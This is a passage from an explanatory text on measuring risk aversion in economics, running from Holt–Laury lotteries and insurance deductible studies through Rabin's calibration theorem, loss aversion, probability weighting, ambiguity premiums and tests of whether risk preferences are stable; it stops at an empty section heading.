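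Careless answers can also be mistaken for an attitude to risk. In the first low-stakes list, 28 of the 212 participants went back to A after choosing B. Someone who tossed a coin in every row would make five safe choices on average and would seem slightly risk-averse. In most other tasks the bias goes the other way, according to *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies. It found no credible link between cognitive ability and risk aversion after accounting for how errors distort the results.

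Estimates of risk aversion also depend on how participants are paid. Some researchers save money by paying only a few of their participants. Anderson, Freeborn and McAlvanah (2019), in *Pay Every Subject or Pay Only Some?*, found that this produces lower estimates than paying everyone.

### Counting the prize or counting total wealth

The bounds of 0.41 and 0.68 apply if people judge a $2 prize as if they owned nothing else. Expected utility is normally calculated from final wealth instead, as in the coin-flip example. The table shows what the same six safe choices imply if people add the prize to their other wealth.

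| Other wealth counted | Lower bound on γ | Upper bound on γ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| $100 | 30 | 52 |
| $1,000 | 300 | 520 |
| $100,000 | 30,000 | 52,000 |

The choices mostly determine the estimate of absolute risk aversion, which is between about 0.3 and 0.5 per dollar when other wealth is large compared with the prizes. γ is this figure times wealth, so it rises with every extra dollar of assumed wealth. A γ of 30,000 is not believable as a general description of anyone. A person with $100,000 and a γ that high would pay $49,999 to avoid the $50,000 coin flip. Matthew Rabin proved a general theorem about this kind of absurd result in 2000.

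Holt and Laury have some evidence on which money people count as wealth when they choose. Participants repeated the low-stakes list after the high-stakes one, when some of them had just won $77. Of these winners, 21 made the same number of safe choices as before, 11 made more and 14 made fewer. They apparently did not add their winnings to the new prizes, since with a modest γ that would have made them almost risk-neutral about a dollar or two. But the result is little evidence about total wealth, because $77 makes almost no difference to someone who already counts $100,000.

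### Inferring risk aversion from insurance

Insurance choices show how people deal with risks outside the laboratory. Cohen and Einav (2007), in *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, studied 105,800 new customers of an Israeli car insurer between 1994 and 1999. Nearly all of them chose between two deductibles. On average, a customer could pay 191 shekels more for the policy to cut the deductible on each claim by 578 shekels, from 1,453 to 875. (A dollar was worth about 3.5 shekels.) About 18% chose the lower deductible.

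A risk-neutral driver should pay the 191 shekels only if they expect more than 0.33 claims a year. The average was 0.245. Using a Taylor expansion like the one behind the Arrow–Pratt approximation, Cohen and Einav show that a driver is indifferent when absolute risk aversion is about

A = (extra price ÷ (claim rate × saving per claim) − 1) ÷ average deductible.

For the average driver and menu, the threshold level of risk aversion is (191 ÷ (0.245 × 578) − 1) ÷ 1,164 = 0.0003 per shekel, or about 0.001 per dollar. An average driver who takes the low deductible is at least this risk-averse, and one who declines it is at most this risk-averse.

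However, some customers may choose the low deductible because they expect more accidents. Those who chose it did make more claims, 0.309 a year against 0.232 for those with the regular deductible. Cohen and Einav therefore estimated the distributions of accident risk and risk aversion together. They inferred how risk varies among drivers from the number of claims, and how risk aversion varies from the choice of deductible, given that risk. Changes in the menu over time help because similar drivers faced different prices. The method assumes that drivers know their own claim rates, that the choice of deductible does not change how they drive, and that the logarithm of risk aversion follows a bell curve.

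| Driver | Absolute risk aversion per dollar | Would risk this much to win $100 on a fair coin | γ, using annual income as wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.000026 | $99.74 | 0.37 |
| 75th percentile | 0.00029 | $97.14 | 4.3 |
| 90th percentile | 0.0027 | $78.34 | 39 |
| Mean | 0.0067 | $56.05 | 97 |

The mean γ of 97 is about 260 times the median because a minority of very cautious drivers pulled it up. Most drivers were close to risk-neutral about losing $100, so the mean describes almost nobody in the sample.

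The exact size of the gap depends on the assumed bell curve. More than 80% of customers declined the low deductible, which shows only that their risk aversion was below some limit, and the shape of the curve determines how far below. As a check, Cohen and Einav calculated the lowest mean γ that the choices allow by treating everyone who declined as risk-neutral and everyone who accepted as only just willing to accept. The mean fell to about 19, which is still high.

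The estimates could also be wrong because drivers lose more than the deductible in a crash. They lose time and may need to rent a car. If these losses were as large as the average deductible, all the estimates of risk aversion should be halved. Drivers who overestimate their chance of an accident would also look more risk-averse than they are.

Customers with more expensive cars and more education tended to have higher absolute risk aversion. This may not contradict the common view that a person's absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, because, as Cohen and Einav note, they compared different people, not the same person before and after getting richer. Cautious people may save more and so become wealthier.

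The estimate of γ also depends on the measure of wealth. Cohen and Einav multiplied absolute risk aversion by average annual income after tax, about $14,500, but called it questionable to treat income as the relevant wealth. With $100,000 instead, the median γ would be 2.6 and the mean 670. They applied the same conversion to the choices of Holt and Laury's 18 high-stakes participants, using American income, and got a mean γ of 866. If utility depends only on the prize, a participant who made seven safe choices, close to the average for that group, has a γ between 0.68 and 0.97.

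### Inferring it from consumption and share returns

Economists can also estimate γ without observing anyone choose a gamble. An investor who holds both shares and a safe asset should be unable to gain by moving a dollar from one to the other. Shares usually return more, but they tend to do badly in years when people consume less and an extra dollar is worth more to them. At the best mix these two effects cancel. With power utility, this means that

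E(g^(−γ) × (share return − safe return)) = 0,

where g is next year's consumption divided by this year's. This is a form of the consumption Euler equation. A researcher collects data on consumption and returns, and looks for the γ that brings the average closest to zero.

Suppose shares return 23 percentage points more than the safe asset in good years and 13 points less in bad ones, and the two are equally likely. If consumption grows by 4% in good years and not at all in bad ones, the equation gives a γ of about 14.5. If it grows by 3% and 1% instead, γ is about 29. Average growth is the same, but growth varies half as much, so risk aversion must be about twice as high to explain the same premium. Small errors in measuring consumption can therefore change the estimate a lot.

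The method also assumes that investors choose the best mix and that the utility function has the right form. Power utility is a problem because it uses one number, γ, for both people's risk aversion and their willingness to shift consumption from one year to another. Someone could dislike risk but not mind consumption that varies from year to year.

*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that used this approach but kept the two attitudes separate. Its estimate of the mean γ, corrected for publication bias, is about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. For the $50,000 coin flip, increasing γ from 1 to 7 raises the premium from $13,400 to $43,900.

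The correction greatly reduced the estimates. The working-paper version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), reports uncorrected means of 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance. Researchers who get a γ that is negative or statistically indistinguishable from zero tend to suspect an error and try again or leave it out. They have no such reason to discard an estimate that is much too high. Suppose the true γ is 1 and a study's standard error is 5. Its estimate could easily be −5 or 7, but a positive estimate would have to be nearly 10 to be statistically significant. If journals published only significant positive estimates, the imprecise studies would all report a γ far above the truth.

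Without such selection, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the precise ones. Elminejad and colleagues found that low estimates were missing, and that estimates were higher where standard errors were larger. They fitted a line to this relationship and used it to estimate γ at a standard error of zero. Four versions of the line gave estimates of 0.7 to 1.1 in economics and 1.1 to 3.2 in finance.

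This correction assumes that precise and imprecise studies would report the same γ on average if there were no selection. That may be false, because the choice of method can affect both the estimate and its precision. Elminejad and colleagues therefore tried five more techniques that do not rely on a straight line. In economics, all five gave a mean of about 1 or less. The finance figure is much less secure, because the means ranged from 0.6 to 11.2, and the published range of 2 to 7 leaves out both extremes. The highest mean came from a model that failed a test of its assumptions, but the lowest came from the only technique that does not need the assumption about precision.

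Estimates from the two fields, which Elminejad and colleagues separated by journal, may differ because finance papers concentrate on asset prices, while economics papers more often model the whole economy. Share returns vary much more than consumption, which can push up the estimate of γ, as the example above shows. If something other than risk aversion also raises the return on shares, a model that omits it will give too high a γ. The kind of people studied probably does not explain the difference, because estimates for shareholders were about 6 points lower than those for mixed samples. Finance journals still reported a γ about 6 points higher than economics journals after the analysis controlled for such differences in data and method.

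Economists often assume higher values than these. Elminejad and colleagues also collected 446 values that researchers had assumed in their models. The median was 6 in both fields, and the most common choice was 10.

### What to report with an estimate

Anyone reporting an estimate of γ should give the stakes, because Holt and Laury's participants were more cautious about hundreds of dollars than about a few. They should also say whether the calculation counted only the prize, a year's income or all of the person's wealth. A γ of 50 could mean that the person is extremely cautious, or that an ordinary person made choices about $2 and the calculation included $100 of other wealth.

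Estimates of risk aversion depend on the form of the utility function, even when the stakes and wealth are fixed. When Cohen and Einav replaced the quadratic approximation used for their main estimates with exponential utility, the mean γ fell from 97 to 44.

A list of choices places one person's risk aversion within a range, and any inconsistent answers make that range less reliable. For a group, the spread between people is as important as the standard error of the mean. A meta-analysis also has to allow for differences between studies. Elminejad and colleagues estimated that an ideal study would find a γ of 1.2 in economics, with a 95% interval from −10 to 13, and 7.2 in finance, with an interval from −4 to 18.

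It also helps to report the choice itself, so that others can redo the calculation with different assumptions. For the lottery ticket, the report would say that the participant asked $8 for an even chance of $20 or nothing. With power utility over the prize alone, γ is 0.24, or from 0.13 to 0.34 if the stated price could be off by a dollar. With power utility over total wealth of $100,000, the same price gives a γ of about 4,100.

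## Small gambles and the limits of expected utility

By the Arrow–Pratt formula, a person with $100,000 and a relative risk aversion of 2 has a risk premium of ten cents for a fair coin flip to win or lose $100. If the person would instead win $110 on heads and lose $100 on tails, the expected gain is $5 and the premium is about 11 cents, so the person should take the bet. Yet many people refuse it. To do so, someone with power utility and $100,000 would need a relative risk aversion of about 91, and would then pay $49,600 to avoid a coin flip to win or lose $50,000.

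The problem gets worse as the stakes shrink. Gabaix (2003), in *14.13 Economics and Psychology (Lecture 5)*, calculates that someone with $100,000 would need a γ of about 900 to refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. For an even chance of ending up with $50,000 or $100,000, the sure amounts that people typically find just as good imply a γ between 1 and 10. These calculations assume power utility, but choosing a different concave function would not help.

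### Rabin's calibration result

Suppose that a person has a concave utility function over wealth and, however much they own, would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. Refusing at wealth w means that

u(w + 11) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 10).

The eleven dollars above w are together worth no more than the ten dollars below it, so the average dollar above is worth at most 10/11 of the average dollar below. Because the curve is concave, the dollar at w + 11 is worth no more than the average above, and the dollar at w − 10 is worth no less than the average below. The value of an extra dollar therefore falls to at most 10/11 of its starting value as wealth rises by $21. The person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, so the same proportional drop occurs over each further $21.

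Let an extra dollar at the person's present wealth be worth 1. The first $21 of any prize is then worth at most 21, the next $21 at most 10/11 of that, and so on. Even an infinite prize is worth no more than

21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 21 × 11 = 231.

In the other direction, each $21 lost hurts at least 1.1 times as much as the $21 before it. A loss of eight such steps, or $168, costs at least

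21 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) = 240.

The person must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $168 or winning a billion dollars. The argument, including the $21 step, comes from Rabin's *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), which uses a tighter bound to lower the $168 to $100.

Balter, Chau and Schweizer (2022), in *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited*, shorten the proof and lower the figure to $88 by using concavity once more. The last dollar of an $11 loss hurts at least as much as the first ten do on average, so losing $10 reduces utility by at most 10/11 as much as losing $11. Each $11 of wealth therefore adds at most 10/11 as much utility as the $11 below it, and this decline repeats every $11 instead of every $21. The bound cannot fall much further, because a person with exponential utility who is just indifferent to the small bet starts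 refusing every prize only when the even-chance loss reaches about $76.

| Always refuses to risk $100 for an even chance of | Refuses any prize at this risk (Rabin) | Refuses any prize at this risk (Balter and colleagues' formula) |
|---|---|---|
| $101 | $10,000 | $7,070 |
| $105 | $2,000 | $1,575 |
| $110 | $1,000 | $880 |

The result doesn't require the person to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, an assumption that may seem too strong because a millionaire might not care about $100. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever they have less than $350,000, and above that we know only that their utility does not become convex. Rabin calculates that with $340,000 they would refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. There is also some direct evidence that people refuse small bets even at high levels of wealth. In an experiment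 in Germany, most of the 41 students preferred a sure amount to a slightly favorable gamble around it, at six amounts from €3,000 to €110,000. Through an arrangement with a casino, they had a small chance of receiving these sums.

The theorem also strengthens Samuelson's argument that a colleague who refused to risk $100 to win $200 should refuse a hundred such bets. Under the same assumptions, the colleague should refuse even a single bet with equal chances of losing $200 or winning $20,000.

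Rabin concludes that expected utility remains useful for large risks but cannot explain caution about small ones. This affects experiments in which economists pay participants in chances to win a fixed prize, instead of in money, to keep risk aversion from distorting the results. The method works under expected utility because a 10% chance of $100 is then worth exactly twice as much as a 5% chance, whatever the utility function. But Rabin points out that people who maximize the expected utility of wealth are almost risk-neutral about such small sums, so the precaution is unnecessary. If participants are noticeably risk-averse about these sums, they do not maximize the expected utility of wealth, and the precaution may not work.

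### Small risks in home insurance

Insurance customers show the same caution with their own money. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, studied the deductibles that 50,000 homeowners chose for their home insurance. Of these homeowners, 83% chose a deductible below the highest on offer, although the lower deductible cost significantly more than the extra money they could expect to receive in claims. Explaining this with a standard model required implausibly high risk aversion.

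A made-up example shows how such a choice implies a high γ. Suppose a homeowner with $100,000 has a 4% chance of making a claim this year, and can pay $100 to lower the deductible from $1,000 to $500. The expected saving is $20. With a γ of 2, the lower deductible is worth about $20.30 to the homeowner. Paying $100 for it makes sense only if γ is above about 233, and a person with that γ would pay up to $49,850 to avoid the $50,000 coin flip.

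Not all customers are this cautious. Only 18% of the Israeli drivers whom Cohen and Einav studied took the low deductible, though they faced different prices and risks from the homeowners. A homeowner in the example who believed the chance of a claim was 20% would pay the $100 even if they were not risk averse.

### Replies that keep expected utility

Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, argue that Rabin's result counts against the model in which utility depends on final wealth, but not against expected utility theory itself. The theory's axioms allow outcomes to be either levels of final wealth or amounts of income, meaning gains and losses from the bet itself. Rabin traces the utility curve step by step as the person gets richer. If utility depends only on income, however, the person starts every bet at zero income, so refusing the same small bet at every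 level of wealth reveals only the shape of the curve near zero.

One of their examples is the function

v(y) = √(200 + y) − √200

for an income y between −$100 and $100, continued as a straight line on either side. A person with this utility function refuses to lose $100 against a gain of $110, however much they own. But they would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,700, so their caution about small bets has no absurd consequence for large ones.

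The drawback of this reply is that wealth no longer matters. The person would invest the same number of dollars in stocks with $10,000 as with $10 million, which Cox and Sadiraj themselves call implausible. So they propose a third model, in which utility depends on initial wealth and income separately, and show that Pratt's comparison between people also holds in this model.

Economists who favor prospect theory answer that utility of income is reference dependence under another name, because the person judges outcomes as changes from a reference point and not as levels of wealth. Whether to call this expected utility is partly a matter of definition. But it gives up the assumption, used in the earlier calculations, that moving a sure amount from the gamble to the person's wealth leaves the premium unchanged. For example, someone who weighs each dollar lost as heavily as two dollars gained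 would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. Given a choice between a sure $10 and an even chance of $21 or nothing, the same person might see no losses and take the gamble, although the two choices differ only by a sure $10.

An experiment in Rotterdam tested for this effect with 77 students, mostly of finance, who received €10 for taking part and could lose no more than that. In each of the four sessions, two students played one of their choices for real money. When the experimenters offered an even chance of winning €11 or losing €10, 88% refused.

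The experimenters then tested whether the students refused because they gave too little weight to a 50% chance of winning. For each student, they measured the chance of winning at which the gain and the loss would get equal weight, assuming that people weigh probabilities the same way for gains and losses. This chance averaged 63%, and even at these better odds, 74% refused. When the experimenters measured the weights for gains and losses separately, the chance averaged 52%, and 87% refused.

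Finally, the students faced one choice in two forms that led to the same final amounts. In one form, they received €10 and then decided whether to risk losing it for a gain of €11. In the other, they chose between a sure €10 and a gamble for €21 or nothing. In the first form, 78% chose the safe option, compared with 62% in the second. This difference contradicts any theory in which only final wealth matters. The experimenters concluded that loss aversion is the only cause of such refusals, but that seems too strong. If most students saw no losses in the second form, as the experimenters assumed, something else must have led many of the 62% to choose the sure €10.

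Whitmeyer (2025), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, keeps expected utility and final wealth but questions the probabilities. Rabin assumes that the person believes the chances are even. If they put their chance of winning at 47%, a bet to lose $10 or gain $11 has a negative expected value for them, and they would refuse it even if they were not risk-averse. Whitmeyer proves that if the person's beliefs are unknown, refusing one bet implies refusing only bets that risk at least as much and offer no better a ratio of gain to loss. The proof also allows the value of money to depend on which event occurs, so the person's other choices cannot simply reveal their beliefs. This defense of expected utility is natural for insurance, where customers have to guess their own chance of a claim. It is harder to accept for a coin flip, since the person would have to expect to lose whichever side they bet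 on.

### Loss aversion and first-order risk aversion

Loss aversion means weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain, both measured from a reference point. It is part of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In the simplest version, a gain of y dollars has value y and a loss of y dollars has value −λy, where λ is about 2.

To find the compensation Π that a person needs to accept a fair flip for σ dollars, add Π to both outcomes. Heads then brings a gain of σ + Π and tails a loss of σ − Π. The person is indifferent when

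σ + Π = λ(σ − Π),

which gives

Π = σ × (λ − 1) ÷ (λ + 1).

With a λ of 2, this is one third of σ, as Gabaix shows. The same person would pay one quarter of σ to avoid a flip they already face. The two amounts differ because paying to avoid the flip is itself a loss, so it counts double.

| Fair flip for | Compensation needed with γ = 2 and $100,000 | Compensation needed with a loss weight of 2 |
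|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.00001 | $0.33 |
| $100 | $0.10 | $33 |
| $10,000 | $990 | $3,333 |
| $50,000 | $20,700 | $16,700 |

Loss-averse people require far more compensation for small flips than expected utility implies, but less for the $50,000 flip. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains rejects an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning anything above $2,000. The kink in their utility curve at zero makes them cautious about small bets without making extra money worth less to them as they get richer.

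In 1990 Uzi Segal and Avia Spivak named the two patterns in the table. With second-order risk aversion, the premium for a small gamble shrinks in proportion to the variance, as in the Arrow–Pratt formula. With first-order risk aversion, it shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation, so halving the stakes halves the premium instead of quartering it. In Gollier's derivation, which multiplies every outcome by k, first-order risk aversion makes the slope of the premium at k = 0 positive instead of zero. A smooth utility function over wealth always gives second-order risk aversion.

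This may explain some of the huge estimates of γ from small bets. If a researcher fits the Arrow–Pratt formula to a person who needs compensation of one third of σ, the estimate is

γ = 2 × wealth ÷ (3σ).

For a person with $100,000, that is about 7 for a $10,000 flip, 670 for a $100 flip and 67,000 for a $1 flip, although the person's attitude to risk is the same in all three cases.

Refusing fair bets does not by itself show that a person's utility has a kink. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion*, derive a kink from the assumption that someone refuses every fair bet with equal gains and losses. They divide the inequality by the size of the bet and let that size approach zero. But this shows only that the utility curve is at least as steep for losses as for gains at the reference point, so the slopes could be equal. A person with logarithmic utility,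 which has no kink, also refuses every fair bet. A kink can be detected from how much compensation people need as the stakes become very small.

First-order risk aversion can also explain why some investors hold no stocks, which a smooth utility function could not. In the earlier example, where stocks returned either 23% or −13% with equal chances and the safe asset returned nothing, an investor with a γ of 3 put 54% of their wealth into stocks. An investor who counts losses double would buy none, because the 13% loss counts as 26%, which is more than the 23% gain.

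However, both explanations require the person to judge each risk separately. Suppose someone counts losses double. They would pay $2.50 to avoid a $10 coin flip judged on its own. If they already face a normally distributed risk with a standard deviation of $1,000, and judge the flip by its effect on their total gain or loss, they would pay only about one cent to avoid it, because the kink matters only when the larger risk leaves them within $10 of the reference point. Rabin therefore combines loss aversion with a tendency to assess risky choices in isolation.

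Background risk is also a problem for other alternatives to expected utility. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments like Rabin's apply to these theories in general. But its argument against probability weighting assumes that a person refuses the small bet whatever other risks they face. Critics find this implausible, since those other risks can make the small one negligible.

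### Premiums from probability weighting

People may also be cautious because they give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities justify. In rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, a person ranks the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best. If the worse of two outcomes has probability p, its decision weight is h(p), where h is the person's weighting function, and the better outcome gets 1 − h(p). The person then averages the utilities using these weights instead of the probabilities.

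In the dual theory that Menahem Yaari published in 1987, utility is simply the amount of money, so any risk aversion must come from the weights. The premium for a fair flip for σ is then

π = (2h(½) − 1) × σ.

If tails gets a weight of 0.58, the premium is 16% of the stake, or $16 for the $100 flip and $8,000 for the $50,000 flip. This is first-order risk aversion without a kink in utility. The person refuses to risk $10 to win $11, because the weighted gain is 0.42 × $11, or $4.62, and the weighted loss is $5.80. With logarithmic utility as well as these weights, the premium for the $50,000 flip is about $20,700, compared with $13,400 from the utility function alone.

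Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2016), in *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes*, derived a counterpart to the Arrow–Pratt formula that covers both sources of caution. Suppose that a fair flip for σ takes place only with a small probability q, and that otherwise the person ends up either better or worse off than the flip could leave them. For a small flip, the amount they would give up to replace it with a sure result is about

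π ≈ ½Aσ² + ¼Bqσ.

The first term is the Arrow–Pratt premium. In the second, B is −h″ ÷ h′, which measures the curvature of the weighting function just as A measures the curvature of the utility function. The second term depends on σ rather than σ², so it dominates when the stakes are small enough.

For other kinds of gamble, the second term uses the maxiance, which is Eeckhoudt and Laeven's name for the expected value of the better of two independent draws from the gamble, minus the expected value of one draw. For the $50,000 flip, the better of two draws is a gain three times in four, so the maxiance is $25,000. In the dual theory, if the weighting function is h(p) = p + 0.3p(1 − p), the premium for any gamble is exactly 0.3 times its maxiance, or $7,500 for this flip.

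Probability weighting can also explain why people buy full insurance at more than the expected loss, which Mossin's theorem rules out under expected utility. A person who uses decision weights and has a smooth utility function should buy full cover as long as each dollar of it costs less than the weight they give the loss. If they give a 1% chance of a loss a weight of 4%, full cover is worth buying at up to 4 cents per dollar, four times the expected loss.

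Evidence from real insurance markets suggests that the weights matter. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* fitted a model with curved utility, loss aversion and probability weighting to households' choices of deductibles for car and home insurance. It found that probability weighting played a large role, curved utility a small one and loss aversion none. This seems to contradict the Rotterdam experiment, in which weighting explained little and loss aversion a lot. The results could be compatible, because a coin flip mixes a gain with a loss, whereas an insurance customer may see both the price of the policy and an uninsured claim as losses. If both count double, loss aversion gives no reason to prefer one to the other. A claim is also less likely than either result of a coin flip, and people distort small probabilities the most.

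### Negative premiums for long shots

Experiments suggest that most people's weighting functions make them cautious about some risks and eager for others. In Eeckhoudt and Laeven's formula, B is positive when the risk is among the person's worst possible outcomes and can become negative when it is among the best. When B is negative, the weights reduce the premium and may make it negative, in which case the person would pay to keep the risk.

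In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight of a gain that has probability p:

w(p) = p^β ÷ (p^β + (1 − p)^β)^(1/β).

With a β of 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated β at 0.61 for gains. The table applies this estimate to a ticket that pays $1,000 or nothing, for a person whose utility is the amount of money.

| Chance of winning $1,000 | Expected value | Certainty equivalent | Money premium |
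|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | $55 | −$45 |
| 5% | $50 | $132 | −$82 |
| 50% | $500 | $421 | $79 |
| 95% | $950 | $793 | $157 |

The person would refuse to sell the 1% ticket for five times its expected value, but would sell the 95% ticket for $157 less than its expected value. The premium for the 1% ticket depends heavily on β. Eeckhoudt and Laeven cite estimates of β from 0.57 to 0.94, which give premiums from −$55 to −$3. Curved utility also makes the premium less negative. If the value of a gain is its amount raised to the power of 0.88, as Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the premium at a β of 0.61 is −$27.

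For losses, the same distortion makes people want insurance. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a β of 0.69 for losses, which gives a 1% chance of losing $1,000 a weight of about 4%. A person who values every dollar equally would then pay about $40 to avoid that risk, about four times the expected loss. The distortion can therefore lead the same person to buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Friedman and Savage had explained this behavior with a utility curve that steepens in the middle.

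Prospect theory also allows a negative premium at even odds if neither outcome is a gain, because in the full theory each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. With a power of 0.88 for losses and no probability weighting, an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing is only as bad as a sure loss of $455. The expected loss is $500, so the premium is −$45. The person prefers the gamble to paying $500 for certain, although they would need a large premium to accept a flip that mixes gains with losses.

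### The premium for unknown probabilities

All these models can give a premium when the person knows the probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which people seem to want something extra when they don't know the probabilities. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A person wins $100 if they draw the color they bet on. Many people would rather draw from the first urn, whichever color they bet on.

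No single belief about the second urn explains both choices. Preferring the first urn for a bet on red suggests that the person thinks the chance of red in the second is below one half, and preferring it for a bet on black suggests the same about black. But the two chances must add up to one. The usual explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. The ambiguity premium is the expected value a person would give up to avoid this ambiguity, in addition to the risk premium.

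Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Doriana Ruffino derived a formula for small gambles in 2013 that extends Arrow and Pratt's. The person considers several possible sets of probabilities and has some view of how likely each is to be the true one. Each set gives the gamble a different expected value. If τ² is the variance of these expected values, the total premium for a gamble that is fair on average is about

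π ≈ ½Aσ² + ½θτ²,

where σ² is the variance calculated from the average probabilities, and θ measures how much more the person dislikes uncertainty about the probabilities than ordinary risk. If θ is zero, only the average probabilities matter and the ambiguity premium disappears.

Suppose a person with logarithmic utility and $100,000 will win or lose $10,000 on the flip of a bent coin. They think the chance of heads is either 40% or 60%, and consider both equally likely. The expected result is a loss of $2,000 or a gain of $2,000, so τ is $2,000. With a θ of 0.00002, twice the person's absolute risk aversion, the ambiguity premium is $40. Adding the $500 premium for ordinary risk gives $540, compared with $541 when the model behind the formula is solved exactly. If the person instead considers every chance of heads from 0% to 100% equally likely, the ambiguity premium rises to about $333.

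Both terms of this formula shrink with the square of the stakes so, like expected utility, it predicts almost no premium for small bets. For a $100 flip of the bent coin, the ambiguity premium is less than half a cent. Under a stricter rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, people judge each bet by the least favorable probabilities they consider possible. Someone betting on heads would then assume a 40% chance of winning and an expected loss of $20. Their ambiguity premium is about 20% of the stake for small bets of any size, so this rule can explain a noticeable preference between Ellsberg's urns even when only $100 is at stake.

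## Testing whether risk aversion explains a choice

Risk aversion doesn't explain a choice if that choice is the only evidence of it. For example, a person with $100,000 might turn down a fair coin flip to win or lose $50,000. Being risk-averse means preferring a gamble's expected value for sure to the gamble itself, and the expected value here is the $100,000 the person kept. Without other evidence of risk aversion, saying that the person refused because they are risk-averse only repeats that they refused. The claim that people accept lower expected returns because they are risk-averse is also circular if the lower returns are the only sign of their risk aversion.

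Saying that someone refused a bet on a coin toss because they are risk-averse tells us a little, because it rules out some other explanations, such as that they suspected the coin was biased, objected to gambling or misheard the stakes. But for risk aversion to explain the refusal, three more things should be true. An estimate of the person's risk aversion from one choice should predict their other choices. The curve of their utility function should describe something about them that exists apart from the gamble, such as how much they would benefit from extra money. And the refusal should express what they want, since someone who misunderstands a gamble may refuse it whatever their attitude to risk.

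### Predicting one choice from another

Many households buy several kinds of insurance, so economists can check whether one level of risk aversion fits all their choices. Suppose a household pays $60 to lower its home deductible from $1,000 to $500, with an 8% chance of a claim. With exponential utility, paying makes sense only if absolute risk aversion is at least 0.0006 per dollar. The same household refuses to pay $20 to lower its car deductible from $500 to $250, with a 7% chance of a claim. Refusing makes sense only if absolute risk aversion is at most 0.0004 per dollar, so no single level fits both choices.

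In *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?* (2011), Levon Barseghyan, Jeffrey Prince and Joshua Teitelbaum tested the hypothesis that each household has one stable level of risk aversion by comparing the deductibles that the same households had chosen for their cars and their homes. They assumed that households know their claim rates and maximize expected utility. They rejected the hypothesis, and many households seemed more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars.

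The assumption of expected utility could be at fault. *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, which Barseghyan and Teitelbaum also co-wrote, found a large role for probability weighting. It uses three deductible choices from each of 4,170 households that bought both car and home insurance from one American company.

Researchers can separate probability weighting from curved utility if each menu offers more than two deductibles. Suppose two people each have a 5% chance of a claim and would each pay up to $40 to cut a deductible from $1,000 to $500. The first values every dollar equally but treats the 5% chance as 8%. The second has exponential utility and uses the true chance. For a further cut from $500 to $250, the first would pay up to $20 and the second about $16.

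In the estimates, households treat a 2% chance of a claim as 8%, a 5% chance as 11% and a 10% chance as 16%. However, the main model assumes that each household's attitudes are the same in all three choices and attributes the remaining inconsistencies to random noise, so its fit is not evidence that attitudes are stable. The data also cannot show whether households know the odds and overweight them or overestimate their risk, in which case a false belief would explain the choice.

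*Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* (Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) compares two choices made by over 100,000 American households that bought flood insurance from a federal program. In the same contract, each household chose one of six deductibles, from $500 to $5,000, and a limit on what the policy would pay, up to $250,000. The deductible involves a fairly small sum, while the limit matters when a flood destroys much of the house. Rabin's objection to expected utility concerns small risks, so the theory should fit the choice of limit better.

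Most households (94%) chose one of the two lowest deductibles, and 77% insured their home for at least the full cost of rebuilding it. Nearly all paid more than their expected loss. The deductibles implied a median coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of 108, and the coverage limits implied a median of at least 112. Standard estimates of γ are around 1, which predicts high deductibles and low limits.

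These two figures are close, but they come from different methods. The 108 comes from a statistical model that estimates which attitudes best predict all the households' choices, allowing for some noise. The 112 comes from calculating, for each household, the range of γ that could explain its limit. When Collier and colleagues applied the statistical model to the limits as well, the median γ was only 2.8. That model had to fit both the households that insured fully and the 12% that chose low limits, and it underpredicted coverage by an average of 34 percentage points of the rebuilding cost.

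Even if γ were above 100 for both choices, it would not carry over to other decisions. Studies of how much people work and save often find a γ of about 1. The program tells homeowners what rebuilding would cost, and many may insure for that amount out of habit, which might explain the flood choices better than a high γ would.

A model in which households overweight small probabilities predicted 66% of deductibles correctly, compared with 47% under expected utility, and reduced the average error for coverage to 2 points. But it still needed different attitudes to risk for two parts of the same contract, because it had to assume that households treated a 1.33% chance of flooding as 10% when choosing a deductible and as 3.3% when choosing a limit.

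A stricter test is to predict the insurance choices from estimates made elsewhere. Collier and colleagues did this with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates from laboratory gambles. They predicted 56% of the deductibles correctly and underestimated coverage by 16 points. The accuracy is more impressive because the estimates came from other people facing other risks, but always guessing the more popular of the two lowest deductibles would be right at least 47% of the time.

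Some people may still be consistently more cautious than others, even if no single number describes how cautious they are. Collier and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Liran Einav and others, which examined employees' choices of health insurance, disability insurance and retirement investments. Employees who took more risk in one area were more likely to do so in another. Knowing that someone is more cautious than their colleagues about health insurance therefore helps to predict how they will invest, but it is not enough to calculate the premium they will require.

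### What the curve of the utility function describes

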